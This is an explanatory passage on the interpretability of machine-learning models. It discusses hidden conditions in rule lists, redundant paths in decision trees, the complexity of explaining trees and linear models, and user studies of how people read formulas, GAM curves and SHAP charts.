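Someone who reads only the rule about living alone would expect the list to predict that a 30-year-old who lives alone and has had one admission will return. The list predicts that he won't, because the rule for people under 50 comes first. Each "else if" applies only when the earlier rules don't, so the rule about living alone covers only patients who live alone, are 50 or over and have had fewer than three admissions.

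Some of these hidden conditions are unnecessary. The model also predicts return for patients with three or more admissions, so it predicts return for anyone aged 50 or over who lives alone, however many admissions they have had.

| Rule as printed | With its hidden conditions | What is enough for the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more admissions: return | The same | The same |
| Under 50: no return | Fewer than three admissions, under 50 | The same |
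| Lives alone: return | Fewer than three admissions, 50 or over, lives alone | 50 or over, lives alone |
| Everyone else: no return | Fewer than three admissions, 50 or over, lives with others | Fewer than three admissions, lives with others |

To work out the last column, a reader has to compare each rule with the earlier ones that predict the opposite, which is easy here but harder in longer lists. *No silver bullet* gives an example in which a case matches a rule with five conditions. Two of those conditions are enough to guarantee the prediction, because other rules give the same prediction whenever any of the remaining three fails.

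Hidden conditions do little harm if all the rules make the same prediction. The three rules that CORELS found for the Broward County data all predict an arrest, so each is true when read alone. Only the final prediction, "no arrest", depends on the other rules.

Lists that sort people into many categories are much harder to read. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) shows a list for diagnosing several diseases. One of its rules predicts diabetes for people aged 60 or over whose body mass index is above a certain level. But the rule applies only to patients who are not at risk of depression and are not smokers aged 50 or over with a respiratory illness. For a 65-year-old smoker with a respiratory illness, the list predicts lung cancer instead.

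Lakkaraju and colleagues tested how well 47 students from a Stanford data mining course understood rule sets and rule lists. Each student saw one of the two, both trained on the same medical records and about a dozen rules long, and described in their own words which patients the model would diagnose with a particular disease. Students with the rule set got 81% of the descriptions right, compared with 17% for those with the rule list. Many who had the list ignored the conditions that earlier rules had added.

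The students also answered true-or-false questions about whether a few facts were enough to be "absolutely sure" of a diagnosis. The difference was smaller on these questions, which students answered correctly 97% of the time with the rule set and 82% of the time with the list.

Lakkaraju and colleagues were testing their own method for building rule sets, and a different algorithm produced the rule list, so the two differed in more than format. The list also had no rules for two rare blood cancers. Describing a disease from a list is also more work, as correct descriptions averaged 121 words, compared with 31 for the rule set. Still, the students' typical mistakes suggest that "else if" caused much of the difficulty, even though they already knew how such statements work.

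Rule sets can have hidden conditions. If a patient matches one rule for diabetes and another for depression, the model needs a way to break the tie, and if no rule matches, it needs a default. In Lakkaraju and colleagues' data sets, the tie-breaker or the default decided 14% to 22% of cases.

### Unnecessary conditions in trees

A decision tree shows every condition that leads to a leaf, so readers are less likely to miss one. But some of those conditions may be irrelevant to the prediction.

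A sufficient reason is a set of facts about a case that guarantees the model's prediction, whatever the other features are. It is irreducible if every fact in it is necessary for that guarantee. Suppose a hospital predicts a return if

x2 and (x1 or x3)

where x1 means that the patient is 70 or over, x2 that they have had two or more admissions, and x3 that they live alone. A scoring system with 2 points for the admissions, 1 each for age and living alone, and a threshold of 3 makes exactly the same predictions. So does this tree, which asks about admissions, then age, then living alone:

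| Path | Prediction | An irreducible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than two admissions | No return | Fewer than two admissions |
| Two or more admissions, 70 or over | Return | Two or more admissions, 70 or over |
| Two or more admissions, under 70, lives alone | Return | Two or more admissions, lives alone |
| Two or more admissions, under 70, lives with others | No return | Under 70, lives with others |

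A 60-year-old who lives alone and has had two admissions follows the path x2 = yes, x1 = no, x3 = yes. Her age made no difference to the prediction, and being older can only make this model more likely to predict a return. But if a nurse reads out this path as the reason, the patient may think that being under 70 counted against her.

A path can also leave out something relevant. A 75-year-old who lives alone and has had two admissions reaches her leaf after two questions, neither about living alone. Her family may wrongly conclude that the hospital would not expect her to be readmitted if she were younger. Living alone and having had two admissions are also enough for the hospital to expect it.

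The hospital could ask about living alone before age. Then the path for an older patient who lives with others would include living with others, which is irrelevant to the prediction that the patient will return. These two trees are the smallest that make the right predictions, because any tree that starts with age or living alone needs at least four questions.

A larger tree would not solve the problem either. The two irreducible reasons for predicting a return overlap, since the 75-year-old satisfies both, but each patient follows only one path through a tree. At least one path must therefore contain an extra condition to keep the paths from overlapping. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove more generally that a tree has no redundant conditions only if every path is itself an irreducible reason, which they consider very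 unlikely in practice.

They also prove that the redundancy can be as large as the number of features allows. Suppose a model predicts a return if a patient has any of ten warning signs. Whatever order a tree checks the signs in, a patient who has only the last one reaches that prediction after nine "no" answers and one "yes". The path therefore has ten conditions, although the last sign alone is enough. A rule set would need ten rules with one condition each.

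### How common are unnecessary conditions?

Izza and colleagues trained decision trees on 67 public data sets with two programs, Interpretable AI and ITI. Interpretable AI is designed to produce readable trees, and they limited its trees to six questions per path. The ITI trees were deeper on average. About 32% of the paths in the Interpretable AI trees had at least one redundant feature, compared with 47% in the ITI trees.

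These paths covered 20% and 38% of all possible combinations of feature values. The share of real people who would follow them could be quite different, because many combinations rarely or never occur.

Larger trees seem to have more redundancy on the same data. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) reports that 28% of the paths were redundant in a tree predicting re-arrest with 53 paths, compared with 53% in one with 306 paths. But small trees can also be highly redundant, as in a tree for mushroom data where 80% of the 20 paths were redundant.

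Rudin and others recommend algorithms that search for the best small tree, but the paths in these trees can also contain unnecessary conditions. Izza and colleagues examined four published examples with five to nine leaves and found unnecessary conditions in 55% to 75% of the paths. In a tree for tic-tac-toe positions, one path had five conditions, although two were enough to determine the prediction.

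Another small tree predicts re-arrest from prior offences, age and juvenile crimes. It predicts re-arrest for any 20-year-old with two prior offences, whatever their juvenile record. If the defendant has no juvenile crimes, however, the path to the prediction includes that fact, and a judge who read the path might think the clean juvenile record counted against the defendant.

Redundant paths also appeared in all 24 trees that Izza and colleagues took from textbooks, surveys and similar publications. Eight of these trees have only three leaves, but even a tree that small usually has a redundant path. Suppose a tree predicts a return only for patients who have had two or more admissions and are 70 or over. For a patient under 70 with two admissions, the path to "no return" includes both admissions and age. Being under 70 is enough for that prediction, because patients with fewer admissions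 get it too.

In very deep trees, a path can be many times longer than the reason for the decision. One path in a tree trained on thyroid data had 40 conditions, although five or six features were enough to guarantee the prediction. Part of this difference arises because deep trees often test the same feature several times.

Izza and colleagues conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. Defenders of trees can reject that definition. A path with a redundant condition is still true in that everyone who meets all its conditions gets the prediction. Fürnkranz and colleagues found that people have no general preference for short rules. But a reader who takes every condition on a path to be a reason for the prediction will often be wrong.

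### Which reasons are hard to find?

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compare models by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about their predictions. A question is easy in this sense if some method can always answer it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. For the hard ones, every known method can take exponentially longer as the model grows, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists. These are the results for models with yes-or-no features:

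| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these facts guarantee the prediction? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | Hard | Easy | Even harder |
| How few features would have to change to reverse it? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| How many of the possible cases with these facts get a "yes"? | Easy | Hard | Hard |

The results support the common view that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks. They don't show whether trees or linear models are easier, because that depends on the question asked about the model.

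The smallest sufficient reason is easy to find in a linear model because each feature contributes separately to the total. On the points table for sleep apnoea, a man of 65 with hypertension and a body mass index of 42 scores 12 and screens positive because his score is above 1. The lowest possible score is −6, for a woman under 60 with neither hypertension nor a high body mass index. We can find the reason by starting from −6 and adding the man's facts one at a time, beginning with the one that makes the largest difference. Being male raises the score to 0, and being 60 or over then raises it to 4. Together these two facts guarantee a positive result, which no single fact can do.

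In a decision tree, a sufficient reason for a prediction is a set of facts about the patient that rules out every leaf with the opposite prediction. Each fact rules out some of those leaves, but the facts that rule out the most may rule out some of the same ones. A computer may have to try a very large number of combinations to find the smallest set that rules out all of them.

Counting is easier in trees than in linear models because a computer can count the cases at each leaf and add them up. A linear model can have so many combinations of features with different totals that an exact count may take too long. However, Barceló and colleagues also show that a computer can approximate the count efficiently, and that an exact count is easy if the weights are small whole numbers. Scoring systems typically use such weights, so the difficulty hardly affects them.

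### Combining a few simple models

An ensemble is a group of models that vote on each prediction. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows that ensembles of trees and ensembles of linear models behave very differently.

With a fixed number of trees, most of the questions remain easy for a computer to answer, although the smallest sufficient reason is hard to find even for one tree. Three trees with ten leaves each have at most 1,000 combinations of leaves, and a computer can check them all. But a hundred such trees can have up to 10^100 combinations, so an ensemble of many tiny trees can be hard to explain even though anyone could read each tree. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones if a computer has to explain the predictions.

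Combining just two linear models is enough to make it hard to check whether some facts guarantee the prediction. Suppose a lender uses two formulas with the same weights and approves applicants only if the first gives a total of at least T and the second gives a total of at most T. An applicant then needs a total of exactly T. To find out whether a few facts guarantee a refusal, the lender has to check whether any combination of the other features could bring the total to exactly T. This is a version of the subset-sum problem, a well-known hard problem that Bassan and colleagues use in their proof.

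The difficulty depends on weights with many digits. If both formulas are points tables with whole-number totals between 0 and 100, they can produce at most 10,201 pairs of totals, and a computer can track them all. The result therefore matters little for a bank that combines two short scoring systems.

### Removing the unnecessary conditions

Finding the smallest reason for a tree's decision may be hard, but finding an irreducible one, from which no condition can be dropped, is easy. A computer removes one condition from the path and checks whether the remaining ones still rule out every leaf with the opposite prediction. If they don't, it puts the condition back. It does this once for each condition. In tests by Izza and colleagues, this took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for trees built with Interpretable AI and 0.29 seconds for those built with ITI.

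Dropping facts one at a time, as long as the prediction still follows from the rest, may not leave the shortest reason. Suppose a model predicts that a patient will return to hospital if she has had three or more admissions, or if she is over 80 and lives alone, and all three facts are true of her. If the computer drops the admissions first, it has to keep both her age and her living alone. If it drops her age first, it can also drop her living alone and keep only the admissions.

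The choice can be much wider in real trees. In one tree that Izza and colleagues examined, a single path with ten conditions contained 39 irreducible reasons, each with two to four features. All of them are correct, so an organisation could pick the one that sounds most acceptable, and the person affected would not know about the other 38.

Impossible cases can also make a reason longer than it needs to be. A woman of 65 with a body mass index of 42 and no hypertension scores 2 on the apnoea table. If a computer treats "30 or more" and "40 or more" as unrelated features, it will list both along with her age, although the second implies the first. Izza and colleagues describe a version of their method for trees that lets users add rules to exclude impossible combinations.

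For small models, a computer can usually find even the smallest reason for a decision. Ten facts about a patient have only 1,024 possible subsets, which a computer can test almost instantly. The worst case starts to matter only with larger numbers, such as 50 facts, which have about 10^15 subsets. Barceló and colleagues accept that a study of worst cases may not show how difficult a model is to interpret in practice, and they don't claim that their measure captures human understanding. A question listed as easy in their table might still be hard for a nurse without a computer.

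A hospital could spare the nurse this work by printing an irreducible reason next to each leaf. These reasons form a rule set that makes the same predictions as the tree. Every patient matches at least one rule, so the hospital needs no default prediction. Some patients match several, but the rules never contradict each other, because each one guarantees its prediction. The nurse may still prefer the tree for looking up a prediction, since it shows her which question to ask next.

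## Do people who can see inside a model judge its predictions better?

A nurse may be able to work out by hand why a decision tree predicts that a patient will return, but this may not help her decide whether to believe the prediction. Researchers therefore test separately how well people can simulate a model, how closely they follow its predictions, and whether they catch its mistakes.

### Pricing flats in New York

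Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated what flats on Manhattan's Upper West Side had sold for, with the help of a linear model. One version of the model used two features:

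price in dollars = −260,000 + 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet

Another version kept these weights and added six features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. The two versions' predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000, were the same for every flat but one. Some people saw the weights and others saw only the prediction, but everyone saw all eight facts about each flat. Any difference between the groups therefore had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

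In the first experiment, 1,250 participants practised on 10 flats and learned the true price each time. For each of 12 new flats, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the sale price. A separate group worked without a model.

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. But on the ten ordinary flats in the test, they followed those predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature version with hidden weights. Following them would have helped, because the two-feature model was wrong by about $180,000 on average for these flats, while participants who adjusted its predictions were further off and people without a model did worst.

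Those who saw the short formula said they were more confident in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but their estimates didn't reflect this. In the second experiment, 750 new people saw prices divided by ten to resemble those in the rest of the country. The difference in confidence was no longer significant, but the other results were much the same.

In both experiments, of the four groups that had a model, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating prices. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this comparison. They mention that the negative weight on the total number of rooms, which comes from its correlation with bedrooms and bathrooms, may have confused people or looked like a mistake.

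### One bedroom and three bathrooms

The last flat in the test was an invented one with 726 square feet, one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it at $1.5 million, but would have priced the same flat with one bathroom at about $800,000. Few buyers would pay $700,000 for two more bathrooms in a one-bedroom flat, but the formula adds the same amount for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms.

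Everyone who had a model set a higher price for this flat than people without one did. But those who could see the model's weights, including how much each bathroom added to the price, corrected its prediction less than those who couldn't. The effect was small. The variances in the paper imply a difference of about $37,000 on average in the first experiment, and about $7,000 on a prediction of $150,000 in the second.

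The results for a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms are less clear. It sold for $649,000, and the two versions of the model priced it at $1.2 million and $1.1 million. In the first experiment, the estimates of people who saw the weights were not significantly closer to the model's price, yet the paper reports that they were significantly further from the true price. These findings are hard to reconcile, because moving an estimate between the true price and the model's price closer to one takes it the same distance away from the other.

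People who couldn't see the weights expected the model to price these odd flats lower than it did, apparently because they assumed it would allow for the strange layout. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that this false belief may have helped them, because they had just written down a lower number and stayed close to it in their own estimates. People who saw the weights understood the model better and guessed its prediction more accurately, but that guess may have drawn them towards a price that was too high.

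The weights can also change how people value a flat before they see any prediction. In a pilot for the third experiment, people with the two-feature formula gave first estimates that were already close to what the model would predict. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these people had learned the weights from earlier flats and were applying them to new ones. If so, they had started to treat the model's $350,000 weight for a bathroom as what a bathroom is actually worth.

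### Guessing first and getting a warning

In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated the prices of all 12 flats before they heard about the model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. This allowed the researchers to measure how far each person moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

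Someone who first estimates $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and revises the estimate to $1.2 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. The average weight of advice didn't differ significantly between people who saw the two-feature formula and people who had the hidden eight-feature model. It also didn't change significantly when the researchers said the hidden model's predictions came from a human expert instead of a model.

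This time, people who saw the weights corrected the overpriced flats about as well as people who didn't. They may have noticed the strange layout when they made their first estimates, with no formula to distract them. But this experiment also had a shorter practice phase, and people didn't have to guess the model's prediction, so the first estimates may not fully explain the result.

The fourth experiment tested the idea that visible weights distract people. Its 800 participants all used the two-feature model, and nobody had to guess its predictions or give a first estimate. They saw the three-bathroom flat again and a more extreme one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, which the model priced at $1.1 million. Half also saw a red warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

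Without the warning, people who saw the weights again stayed closer to the model's excessive prices. With the warning, everyone corrected the model more, and the difference between those who saw the weights and those who didn't was no longer significant for either flat. The difference almost vanished for the first flat, but the result for the extreme flat doesn't rule out a small one.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the problem to information overload. That fits the results, but two weights and a constant are not much information. People may instead have found the high price more convincing because they could see how the model calculated it. The warning cannot rule this out, since it also included a request to consider the unusual layout, and doing so would lower people's estimates whatever the reason for their mistake.

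The experiments included only three unusual flats, and the model overpriced all of them for the same reason. Someone who simply distrusted high prices would have looked good at catching errors. The model also made large mistakes that nobody could have caught from the facts on the screen. It underpriced an ordinary three-bedroom flat by $560,000, which is more than its error on the real flat with two bathrooms.

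### Data scientists reading charts

The participants in these experiments were lay people, who may not be used to reading formulas. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied data scientists instead. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company each received a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Six saw the curves of a generalized additive model (GAM), and five saw charts that SHAP, a post-hoc method, produced for a black box.

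The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, which made the predictions spike at 38. The same kind of fault had caused the sudden drop in risk in the intensive care data. Only four of the 11 data scientists questioned the spike. One who had the GAM said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

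Only one participant noticed that three categories of government worker were the same category, and three noticed that two features recorded the same information about education. On average, participants identified 2.5 of six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Some saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. They were less confident that the model was reasonable than people who saw correct charts, but they considered it just as ready for use. Across all groups, about two thirds of participants rated it above neutral.

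GAM readers made fewer mistakes than SHAP readers when reading facts off the charts. But only 2% of the people surveyed accurately described what the score on the axis of the single-feature charts meant, and 48% didn't understand it at all. Many of them thought it was the model's prediction or the person's actual income category.

More experienced people generally read the charts more accurately and were less willing to put the model into use. But the spike in the late thirties worried a participant with two months of experience, while one with four years saw no "red flags", even though the researchers had scrambled that person's charts.

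### Is it better to work for the answer?

In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) asked 119 machine-learning practitioners five multiple-choice questions about a model of the same income data. Some had the curves of a GAM, some had SHAP charts, and others had one of two interactive dashboards. A control group had a different model and no ready-made charts, so its members had to find or write code to make their own.

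| Group | Correct answers | Average time | Hints used, out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made charts | 59% | 20 minutes | 3.1 |
| GAM curves | 44% | 4 minutes | 1.4 |
| SHAP charts | 42% | 5 minutes | 1.5 |
| Dashboard with a GAM | 41% | 3 minutes | 3.2 |
| Dashboard with SHAP | 42% | 5 minutes | 3.5 |

Each question had five options, two of them correct, so random guessing would have scored 40%. The GAM readers scored barely higher, but they were not guessing. They chose the one implausible wrong option in only 10% of their answers, half the rate expected by chance. In 46% of their answers, they chose a wrong option that the researchers had designed to look plausible.

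The experiment doesn't show that hiding a model improves understanding, because the control group was free to look inside its own model. Its members also used about twice as many hints as the GAM readers, and for at least one question the hint contained the same kind of chart the other groups saw from the start. The results fit Kaur and colleagues' view that people given a finished chart settle for the first answer that seems good enough. But the control group's advantage could come from the extra time, the hints, the different model or the effort of writing code.

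People who answered more questions correctly tended to be less confident. Experienced people were no less likely to settle for a plausible answer in general, although those who had spent more time with such tools were slightly less likely to choose whatever stood out in a chart. Experience did help in the 2020 survey, but that survey mostly asked people to read values off a chart, whereas the newer questions required them to work out why the model had made a prediction or what would change it.

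### Why wrong readings seem plausible

For one question, participants saw how much each feature had raised or lowered a person's score and had to say what the model had predicted. The right answer was a high income, because the positive contributions outweighed the negative ones. One wrong answer, that the model's large negative starting value meant a low income, could attract people who rely on the first thing they notice (anchoring). Another, that the person had never married, could attract people who rely on whatever comes to mind most easily (the availability heuristic).

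Fürnkranz and colleagues connect people's judgements of rules to similar habits. One is the representativeness heuristic, judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. A nurse may accept the rule "if the patient is over 80, lives alone and has had a fall, predict a return" because it describes the kind of frail patient she remembers. She may find "if the patient has had two or more admissions, predict a return" less convincing, even if it is right just as often. Another is the recognition heuristic, favouring what one has heard of, so people may find a rule more credible just because it mentions a familiar disease.

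Readers are sometimes right to prefer a longer rule. Adding a condition never increases the number of patients who match a rule, but it can make the prediction more accurate for those who do. If 60% of patients with two admissions return, and 75% of those who also live alone do, the longer rule is more accurate for the patients it covers. Readers make a mistake when they assume a longer rule is more accurate because the extra condition makes a better story.

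### Seeing the model or being able to change it

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) tested whether people are more willing to use a model if they can see how it works. They asked 280 people to predict how many bicycles customers would rent in a given hour, with a bonus for accuracy. Participants could get help from a GAM with six features, such as temperature and time of day, and knew that it was wrong by 80 bicycles on average. About half saw the model's curves during the introduction.

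The researchers also varied how far people could change the predictions. One group had to use the predictions unchanged or work without the model. A second group could also choose to work without the model, but those who used it could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles. The third group saw all the predictions and could change them freely.

| Condition | Chose the model | Average error with curves shown | Average error with curves hidden |
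|---|---|---|---|
| No changes allowed | 51% | 122 | 137 |
| Changes of up to 50 | 74% | 106 | 113 |
| Any change allowed | No choice to make | 97 | 103 |

Being free to make small changes clearly made people more willing to use the model, as Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had found in 2018 with a hidden model. Seeing the curves made little difference. Of those who saw them, 64% chose the model, compared with 60% of those who didn't. But with so few people, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 11 percentage points to a rise of about 18.

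People who had seen the curves made somewhat smaller errors in all three conditions, but the difference could be due to chance. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to detect an effect of this size reliably. They didn't check whether people paid attention to the curves.

Even people who saw every prediction and could change it freely had an average error of about 100 bicycles, compared with the model's 80. But 68 of the 280 participants beat the model, and all but one of them had access to its predictions. The study doesn't show whether those 68 recognised the model's mistakes or were just lucky.

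### Simulating a model, trusting it and catching its mistakes

These results conflict less than they seem to. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues kept the weights on screen while people priced each flat, so the weights could distract them from an odd layout. Bohlen and colleagues showed the curves once, before the task, and measured the average error over 20 hours, which would hide a failure to correct one or two bad predictions.

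The strongest evidence is that seeing inside a model helps people simulate it, at least when the model is a formula with two weights. There is little evidence that it makes people follow the model more closely, and trusting the model more would help only when it predicts better than they do. People's stated trust is also a poor guide to what they do. Some readers of the short formula said they had more confidence in the model but didn't follow it more closely, and many people who doubted a model with scrambled charts would still have deployed it.

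Whether a transparent model helps people catch a mistake probably depends on where, if anywhere, they could notice it. The three-bathroom flat looks odd to anyone who reads its description, but the formula may draw attention away from that. The spike at 38 was visible in the model's curve, so readers could have found it there, although most didn't. Nothing in the formula or the description suggested that the model had underpriced the three-bedroom flat by $560,000.

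The data scientists in these studies build models for a living. A doctor or judge who uses a model may know less about charts but much more about the cases, like the doctors who recognised the danger in the asthma rule. They might notice an odd case that a data scientist would miss, or be quicker to rationalise a wrong prediction.

An open formula also lets people look for likely errors before they apply it to a case. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see from the model's weights how much it added for each bathroom, so they could invent flats that it would overprice. They say this would have been harder with a black box. A hospital could have someone search a formula for combinations of patient characteristics that it handles badly, and warn staff when such a patient arrives.

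Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases, but they haven't tested this. The warnings in their experiment appeared only on flats they had designed to fool the model. A detector would also flag unusual flats that the model prices correctly, and staff who saw many false alarms might start to ignore the warnings.

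## Does a black box with an added explanation mislead less?

A hospital worried about these failures could instead choose a black box and attach a post-hoc explanation to each prediction. Defenders of simple models argue, with good reason, that most of the failures have little to do with simplicity, so the black box would have them too. Switching would also add the risk that the explanation misstates what the model does.

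### Which failures would a black box avoid?

Whether the reply holds depends on where each failure comes from.

| Failure | Main source | Effect of a post-hoc explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable weights of correlated features | The data, which contain few cases that separate the features | Shares it |
| Weights on suppressor variables | The reader, who takes a correct weight for a link with the outcome | Usually shares it |
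| Rival models | The data, which cannot decide between them | Worsens it |
| Causal misreading | The reader | Shares it, and may worsen it |
| Proxies | The data | Shares it, and the proxy is harder to find |
| Size | The form of the model | Removes it for one prediction, but not for the whole model |

The post-hoc method SHAP splits each prediction into parts:

prediction = average prediction + one contribution per feature

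*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) explains that these contributions exactly describe a model if it is additive, meaning that it adds up a separate term for each feature. Each contribution is then the feature's own term minus that term's average. Linear models are additive, so SHAP can't improve on their weights. For a patient one standard deviation above average in both admissions and nights in hospital, SHAP would return the weights of whichever formula the hospital used. It would also credit the sensor that records only the heartbeat.

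A black box trained on the same patients might divide the credit more evenly, as ridge regression does, but it has no more information about which of the two features matters. An explanation also doesn't reveal what a feature stands for. If a black box learned to predict 4 more late payments for former pupils of the eastern school, SHAP would attribute all 4 to the school, even if 3 reflected ethnicity.

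A black box would leave the hospital worse off when choosing among rival models. For many data sets, software can list every good small tree, but nobody can do the same for neural networks. The hospital would also have to choose an explanation method.

Explanations can also lead readers to mistake a model's predictors for causes, as the advice about office plants in Tešić and Hahn's experiment showed. But with SHAP, the doctors in the pneumonia project might have seen that asthma lowered the neural networks' predictions. People can now catch such a pattern without a readable rule, but they still have to look for it.

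A model's size and the hidden conditions in rule lists do come from the model's form. With a short explanation of one prediction, the reader doesn't have to read a tree with 1,024 leaves, but learns little about the tree's predictions for other people.

### Explanations that misdescribe the model

Suppose a black box gives 4 points to patients who have both diabetes and kidney disease and 0 to everyone else. Half of all patients have each disease, independently, so the average score is 1. For a patient who has only diabetes, SHAP returns

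0 = 1 + 0.5 (diabetes) − 1.5 (no kidney disease)

SHAP makes it look as if her diabetes raises her score by half a point, but she would score 0 with or without it. The 0.5 is the average of two changes in her expected score. If the state of her kidneys is unknown, learning that she has diabetes raises her expected score from 1 to 2. If her kidneys are already known to be healthy, learning about the diabetes doesn't change it. The average is correct by SHAP's definition, but most readers would misunderstand it, a mistake they would avoid if they could read the rule itself.

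Günther and colleagues show a similar problem in a model of heart disease. Among patients who resemble each other, the contribution SHAP assigns to age rises with age. Yet for one of these patients, the model's prediction falls if only her age increases.

Explanations of image classifiers can fail more badly. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered for a prediction. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) describes a test in which Adebayo and colleagues compared maps for trained networks with maps for untrained networks and for networks trained on shuffled labels. The maps often hardly differed, so they could not have shown what the networks had learned.

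### Teachers and property workers compare models

If black boxes have most of the failures of simple models plus one of their own, people should understand simple models at least as well. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested this in two studies with 168 people each. In one, the participants worked in schools, and the models predicted which Portuguese students would fail. In the other, they worked in property rental and leasing, and the models predicted which houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000.

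Everyone worked with a black box (a random forest) and a simple model, in random order. The simple model was either a linear formula or a decision tree, and the black box came with or without SHAP diagrams. For each model, people predicted its output for one case and then named the feature that was most important to the model overall. Everyone had also seen a ranking of the features by importance. According to the paper's counts of answers, these shares named the right feature:

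| Shown in addition to the ranking | Students | Houses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (black box) | 87% | 63% |
| SHAP diagrams (black box) | 96% | 85% |
| Linear formula | 94% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 78% | at most 39% |

For houses, people who saw the tree divided their answers mainly between three features, and the most popular one got 39%. Many chose the feature at the top of the tree or at one of its ends. Bell and colleagues count this as a weakness of trees, but every house passes through the top split, so choosing the feature used there is a reasonable answer to a vague question. Some participants also thought they had to name the feature that mattered most for the case they were shown.

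The tree did better when people had to predict the model's output. In the housing study, people with the tree were significantly more accurate than those who had the formula or only the ranking, and SHAP's small lead over the tree could be due to chance. In the student study, no group did significantly better or worse than the people with the tree. Bell and colleagues combine the tree with the formula in their main comparison, which hides the tree's advantage, and they find no significant difference between simple models and black boxes on either task.

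People did rate the simple models as significantly more confusing in both studies. In the student study, 53% of those who saw the formula reported being confused, compared with 27% for the tree, 38% for SHAP and 20% for the ranking alone. The paper's discussion says that the two kinds of model didn't differ on any of its four measures, but its own statistical tests show the difference in confusion.

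Bell and colleagues conclude that black boxes may be as explainable as simple models, and perhaps more accurate. The most accurate black box for houses was XGBoost, another large collection of trees. Of the houses it ranked in the top quarter, 85% were expensive, compared with 78% for the best simple model. But the participants saw a random forest, which scored 78%, no better than the best simple model.

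Even without SHAP, the black box came with a ranking of features, which is itself a post-hoc explanation. The experiment therefore shows that a formula or a tree may add little to a ranking, and that a formula may confuse people, but it doesn't show that people understand a black box with no explanation. Participants answered no questions about how the features related to real students or houses, so the results provide no evidence about most of the failures in the first table.

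In a 2024 experiment by Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, machine-learning practitioners who read a generalized additive model did barely better than those who read SHAP charts.

### Is transparency enough?

Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, argue that transparency is necessary for understanding but not sufficient. They use a definition from earlier work by Sokol and Flach:

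explainability = reasoning (transparency, given the context)

Readers still have to reason about a transparent model, and whether they succeed depends on what they already know and what they need. For example, a model that is clear to its engineers can be useless to a patient. Sokol and Vogt object that people who call a model interpretable often don't say for whom.

An algorithm can do some of the reasoning needed to understand a decision tree. Suppose a hospital's tree predicts that a patient will return because she has had two admissions, is under 70 and lives alone. The neighbouring leaf covers otherwise similar patients who live with others, and it predicts no return. An algorithm can compare the two leaves and show her that the tree would have predicted no return if she lived with others. The hospital produces this explanation after training the tree, but it is true of the model because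 it comes from the tree itself rather than from a second model that imitates it. Sokol and Vogt therefore consider the line between interpretable models and post-hoc explanations less clear than people often assume.

Defenders can accept nearly all of this. Rudin's main objection is to a second model that only approximates the first, and an explanation taken directly from a tree is not an approximation. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) even propose giving people true explanations of a rule-based model while keeping the rest of it secret. Rudin and her co-authors also agree that interpretability depends on the domain. Sokol and Vogt, for their part, think that models built to respect the constraints of their domain are best for high-stakes decisions.

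The objection does count against anyone who thinks publishing a formula is enough. Sokol and Vogt report no experiment of their own, but they cite the participants in Bell and colleagues' study who misread the tree.

### Simplicity in the clinic

Grote is sympathetic to interpretable models in medicine but thinks the evidence for them is weaker than their appeal suggests. He distinguishes a strong version of the idea, which relies on simple models such as regressions and small decision trees, from a moderate one, which builds readable parts into a neural network. He doubts that simple models can replace neural networks where the networks perform very well, as they often do with medical images.

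Grote's example of the moderate version is a network for reading mammograms that Rudin helped develop. It compares the edge of a suspicious mass with typical edges it has learned, and shows doctors which regions it used. Radiologists ranked a random malignant mass above a random benign one 91% of the time, and the network did so about seven percentage points less often. Grote notes that it is unclear how the network compares with an unrestricted one, or whether it reduces doctors' mistakes. He also asks why a map of the regions used should be more trustworthy when it is built into a network's last layers than when it is added on top.

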